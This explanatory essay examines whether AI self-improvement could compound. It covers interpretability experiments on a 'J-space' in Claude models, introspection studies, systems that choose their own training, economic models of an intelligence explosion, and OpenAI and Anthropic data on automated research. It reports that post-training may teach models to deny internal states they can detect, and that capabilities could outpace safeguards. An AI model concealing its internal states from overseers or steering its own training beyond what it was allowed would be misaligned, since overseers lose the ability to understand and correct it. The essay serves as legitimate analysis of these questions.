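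Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before the answer, "Soccer" was strong in the J-space. When they replaced the soccer direction with an equally strong rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They expected some effect because they had chosen the directions for their influence on words. They therefore took representations of concepts found by Lindsey's method and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

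The model also uses these representations to reason. When it is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the J-space, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar problems, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

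The model can't report on much of its own processing. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish text, it named the language as French but continued to write fluent Spanish. It could not report on the processing that produced the Spanish, much as people can't explain how they conjugate verbs in their own language.

Some evidence also suggests that the model registers its own failures. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that when researchers told Claude not to think about something, the concept often appeared in the J-space anyway, frequently together with the words "damn" and "failure". However, noticing that a week of training has gone wrong is much harder than briefly noticing an unwanted thought.

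The study is named after the theory that the brain has a *global workspace*, a small store of information that many of its systems can read, and that we are conscious of its contents. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists behind a leading version of that theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and that it changed partly in response to their questions. Anthropic says that none of the results shows whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

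### Imitation and intervention

Language models are trained on many descriptions of people noticing their own thoughts, so their reports might imitate such text, and the wording very likely does. Opus 4.1 compared one injection to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools, but the experiment doesn't show that this comparison describes anything inside the model.

Imitation doesn't explain the injection results as a whole, though. The prompt is identical with and without the injection, so a model that only continued the text in a humanlike way would say yes equally often in both cases. Models do behave like this before post-training. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, compared versions of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters:

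| Version of the model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version has learned to talk about injected thoughts, but its answers don't depend on whether one is present. OLMo's developers released copies of the model from each stage of its training. The model could tell whether a thought had been injected only once it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training it to copy good answers was not enough. The last row of the table shows the results after removing an activation pattern that makes the model refuse requests. Macar and colleagues suspect that post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would hide some of what they can detect.

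Researchers have also traced part of the mechanism. One group of features responds to many kinds of injection and suppresses a second group, which otherwise makes the model answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injection. This is more complex than checking whether a single value is too large, but it could still be a general detector of unusual activity.

The interventions therefore give good evidence that some reports depend on internal states, but much weaker evidence that the models understand those states as their own. The experiments used older models than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which may do better or worse.

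### From self-assessment to training

A system can use its uncertainty to choose what to learn. In *active learning*, a method much older than language models, the bird classifier would pick out the clips it was least sure of for the volunteers to label first. This often reduces the number of labels a system needs. R-Zero similarly favours questions on which about half of the Solver's answers agree. So a simple kind of self-assessment already guides training, but people wrote the rule that turns uncertainty into a choice of data. The rule also misses clips that the classifier confidently misidentifies.

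SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, lets a model choose how it is trained. In one experiment, a language model with a billion parameters received a few examples of an ARC-AGI puzzle, chose how to vary them for training, and set its own learning rate and number of passes. The researchers then trained it accordingly. After reinforcement learning had taught it to make better choices, 72.5 per cent of its attempts at new puzzles succeeded, compared with 20 per cent before. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles that this kind of training could solve. The model learned which choices led to good scores, and the experiment didn't test whether it knew anything about its own weaknesses.

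Gurnee and colleagues found that training a model's reflections can change what it does. They trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement. In this experiment, however, people wrote the principles and decided on the training.

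The injection experiments with Claude, Qwen and Llama didn't use the models' reports for training, so they don't show whether introspection would help a model learn. To test this directly, researchers could have a model rate its own weaknesses by topic and choose its training examples to match. They would then train an identical model on examples chosen from the same ratings, shuffled among the topics. If both models improved equally, the self-assessment didn't help.

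## Whether the improvements compound

A model that rated its own weaknesses and chose better training examples would have improved itself once. For improvements to compound, the better model must also make the next improvement easier, by enough to offset the fact that the easiest improvements have already been made.

### Shrinking, steady and growing gains

Suppose an agent rewrites its own harness in rounds, and the first rewrite makes it 10 per cent better. The table shows its total improvement if each gain is half the last (10, 5, 2.5 per cent), if every gain is 10 per cent, and if each gain is a tenth larger than the last (10, 11, 12.1 per cent).

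| Rounds | Halving gains | Steady gains | Growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 37% |
| 5 | 21% | 61% | 78% |
| 10 | 21% | 159% | 336% |

Each rewrite builds on the last, so the gains multiply. If the first rewrite improves the agent by 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, three rounds make the agent 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 = 1.18 times as good. The total gain levels off near 21 per cent, however many rounds follow. A constant percentage gain per round produces exponential growth, and a percentage gain that keeps growing eventually overtakes growth at any fixed rate.

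Gains can also shrink without the total levelling off. If each round's gain is 10 per cent divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the agent improves without limit, but it needs more than 600 rounds to become twice as good.

Several loops that researchers have measured resemble the first column. In the STaR experiment with an exact checker, the ceiling on easier problems rose by 7.2 points and then by 1.9. If each later gain shrank by the same proportion, the total gain would level off just below 10 points, though two rounds are weak evidence of a trend.

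The length of a round matters too. If every round brings a 10 per cent improvement but takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes a year, then infinitely many rounds fit into two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Real rounds can't shrink to nothing, since a large model takes time to train.

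### The work that stays slow

If agents do half of a project instantly and people do the other half at the old speed, the project takes half as long. Even infinitely fast agents have then only doubled its speed. In general,

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (share people do + share agents do / speed-up of that share)

A faster kernel saved so little of Gemini's training time for the same reason. If agents do their half of the work twelve times as fast, the whole job goes 1.85 times as fast. Making them faster still would add little, because even if they did their half instantly, the whole job would only go twice as fast.

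By contrast, the gains grow as agents take over more of the work. If agents do 90 per cent of it instantly, the whole goes ten times as fast, and at 95 per cent it goes twenty times as fast. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research with modest effect, then speed up sharply as the last slow tasks disappeared. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that progress could be held back by a shortage of computing power and by hard-to-automate tasks as they take up more of researchers' time.

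The rule assumes that the slow work is unavoidable. If experiments become almost free to run, a laboratory might run a hundred mediocre ones instead of waiting for a researcher to think of a good one. How far cheap work can replace expensive work is one of the main questions economists have about AI research.

### When feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine diminishing returns and feedback in one condition. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when half as much computing is enough to train a model of the same ability. Let *C* be the capabilities of the models, and Ȧ the rate at which researchers and models improve *A*. An *elasticity* ε is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The total feedback is

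E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

The first term describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. If it were the only term, a value below 1 would mean that a fixed group of researchers made smaller and smaller percentage gains. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. The second term describes the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce better models, which then find better algorithms.

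If E is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology advances. If E is above 1, the growth rate rises even when the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same, which Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*. With made-up values of 0.4 for the first term and 0.8 × 0.5 for the second, E is 0.8 and progress slows. If models become more useful in research and the first factor in the second term rises from 0.8 to 1.4, E is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

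Good's argument therefore has a gap. Machines that can design better machines won't necessarily produce an intelligence explosion, because each design may be much harder than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Their condition holds if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents arrived. At roughly the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9 per cent gain per point would make research 3.3 times as productive after a year, which is a large improvement but still short of the 7.1 times implied by the 15 per cent threshold.

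They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the reports behind the 9 per cent are weak evidence. They also say the figure has been rising, so it could cross the threshold soon despite being below it in September 2026.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model but adds a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research it makes possible. A new AI system has to be tested and deployed before it can speed up research, and some of the potential gain may be lost in the process. Because of the delay, the feedback loop could be strong enough for improvements to compound before any measure of progress showed it.

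### OpenAI's figures on its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. In OpenAI's figures, success depends heavily on the type of work. Two of these figures come secondhand from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

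| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Among broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

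OpenAI warns that some of the rise since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks for their agents. Suppose the agents' success rate stays at 79 per cent on monitoring tasks and 25 per cent on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth to half of their tasks, the overall rate rises from 36 to 52 per cent, even though the agents have not improved at either.

Even so, a real rise of this size could matter more than it seems. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the attempt fails, she does the task herself. At a success rate of 23 per cent, delegating takes her 3.3 hours on average, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. At 46 per cent, it takes 2.6 hours and saves her time.

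In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion from such data. He estimates that the longest tasks on which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time take 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. Early in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview managed four hours at the same success rate on benchmark tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks. Naam's figures show that someone still has to check the agents' work, although agents can be useful for longer tasks, as the example of the three-hour task shows.

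People also still have most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

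*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team based mainly at Princeton University, describes a test of agents on research without a ready-made score. The team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and there were only two cases. But the failure resembles the one in post-training, where agents carried out a chosen strategy well but rarely reconsidered it.

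Any speedup in the laboratory as a whole has to be measured by the models it produces. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024. From May to October 2026, the time agents spent working for each researcher grew elevenfold. Much of that work will affect only later models, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but progress has so far sped up much less than agent use has grown.

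### What "High" self-improvement means

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the day it published these figures. The model is the first the company has released with a rating of High for AI self-improvement under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the framework's 2025 version, a model reaches High if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

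The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if an agent surpassed human research scientists, or if new generations of models arrived in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. The High rating depends on how much a model helps, so a laboratory could have a High-rated model even if each round of improvement gained less than the last. Only the second test for Critical directly measures the pace of progress.

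Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the five tests in the model's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its safety tests. In one, the model gets the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and must find the cause. In another, it must write a kernel that gives the same output as a reference version but runs faster on an OpenAI chip. In a third, it must reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch, and in a fourth, it must improve an already trained language model on a given task within a fixed budget. The last uses data from machine-learning competitions and compares the model's predictions with reference solutions.

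All five have an answer that someone can check, so they provide little evidence about choosing what to research. Mowshowitz thinks they are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. OpenAI has some evidence of that kind from an internal survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with its newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The question closely matches the definition of High, but 28 answers to a hypothetical question can't establish how much faster the researchers work.

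### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic measures automation by who leads each piece of work. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. If that 26 per cent took no time and the rest continued at the old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast under the bottleneck rule. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI helping with work that people lead.

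Anthropic's own estimates of how much faster its models were improving were below a factor of two. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company, with access to data on unreleased models. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models.

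METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share applies to the extra 0.9, the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

In informal polls, staff using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, reporting that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. The two figures may differ because the twelvefold gain applies to about half of the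 work, or because the staff were wrong.

OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. A team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents values them as though they made each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This choice is also hypothetical, but people may think harder about losing four colleagues than about a number in a poll.

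Anthropic's acceleration may have other explanations. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on the Epoch index, and a company can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on researchers, data, experiments and running agents. But acceleration that depends on spending more every year does not sustain itself, as compounding would require.

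METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions. He says the redactions protect commercial secrets and avoid showing other companies how to go faster.

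The evidence now favors the claim that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but this is a single increase in speed. If AI helped no further, the models would keep improving at twice the old rate, and that rate would stop rising. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it found no strong bottleneck for the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding, though, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

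### Harder ideas and slow tests

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the growth needed for an intelligence explosion would have to last far longer than the evidence gives reason to expect. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Another reason is that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear growth in performance, as in chess ratings.

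The number of chip researchers had to grow by about 7 per cent a year to keep up the pace, and companies could hire that many. AI agents could supply additional research effort far faster, as the elevenfold growth in agent time at OpenAI suggests, though an hour of an agent's time isn't worth an hour of a researcher's. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't settle whether the improvements compound. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, Thorstad has good evidence that the first part of E is below 1, and the dispute is over whether the second part is large enough to make up the difference.

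Whether growth looks linear also depends on the scale. The Epoch index rises linearly, by a roughly constant number of points a year. But among the models in METR's benchmark, every five points went with a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. At 14 points a year, that length would grow exponentially, becoming seven times as long each year. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google are a reason to doubt that progress on real research tasks follows this exponential trend.

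Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, made a different objection in a 2018 essay on three laws of artificial intelligence. He argued that faster hardware won't by itself make AI exponentially more intelligent. A more capable system needs new structures as well as more of the old ones, and each new ability needs testing together with the existing ones. The number of combinations to test can grow much faster than the number of abilities. Ten abilities can be combined in 1,023 ways, and eleven in 2,047. A faster computer doesn't shorten any tests that take place in the real world.

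Engineers test only a sample of the combinations and accept some risk, as they do with ordinary software, and simulations can replace some of the physical tests. But the objection still applies where physical processes limit how fast tests can run. Even if better software could plan a nest-box experiment in a second, researchers would still have to wait for the willow tits' annual breeding season.

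AI research needs chips, and AI can help design them. AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for one of Google's chips. In October 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's models had found ways to make parts of its own chip considerably smaller. He added that its human experts could have found the same improvements, but that some would have taken them another month. So AI can speed up part of the hardware loop that Bentley considered slow. But if design takes a year, and manufacture and testing together take another, even instant design would only double the speed of the cycle.

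A loop confined to software doesn't have to wait for new chips, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could accelerate with a fixed supply of them. But they point out that past progress in algorithms depended on growth in computing power. If researchers can find better algorithms only by running larger experiments, a shortage of chips will slow the software loop too.

### Missing measurements

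The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026 describes the future speed and extent of this automation as uncertain, and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. It notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also warns that AI could advance faster than people can measure its capabilities or develop and test safeguards.

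Some of the uncertainty comes from data that companies don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in their laboratories, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The first two figures would show how much of any acceleration comes from larger budgets, and the last would help distinguish agents that save researchers time from agents that contribute ideas.

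It is hard to tell whether one generation of models is better at improving AI than the last. A company uses its newest agents, hires people and buys chips at the same time, so it can't easily separate the agents' effect from the rest. It could isolate their effect by giving similar teams the same research problem and computing budget, with last year's agents for some teams and this year's for others. To find out whether the advantage from newer agents grows, it would have to repeat the experiment with each generation, which would mean making some of its researchers work with outdated tools.
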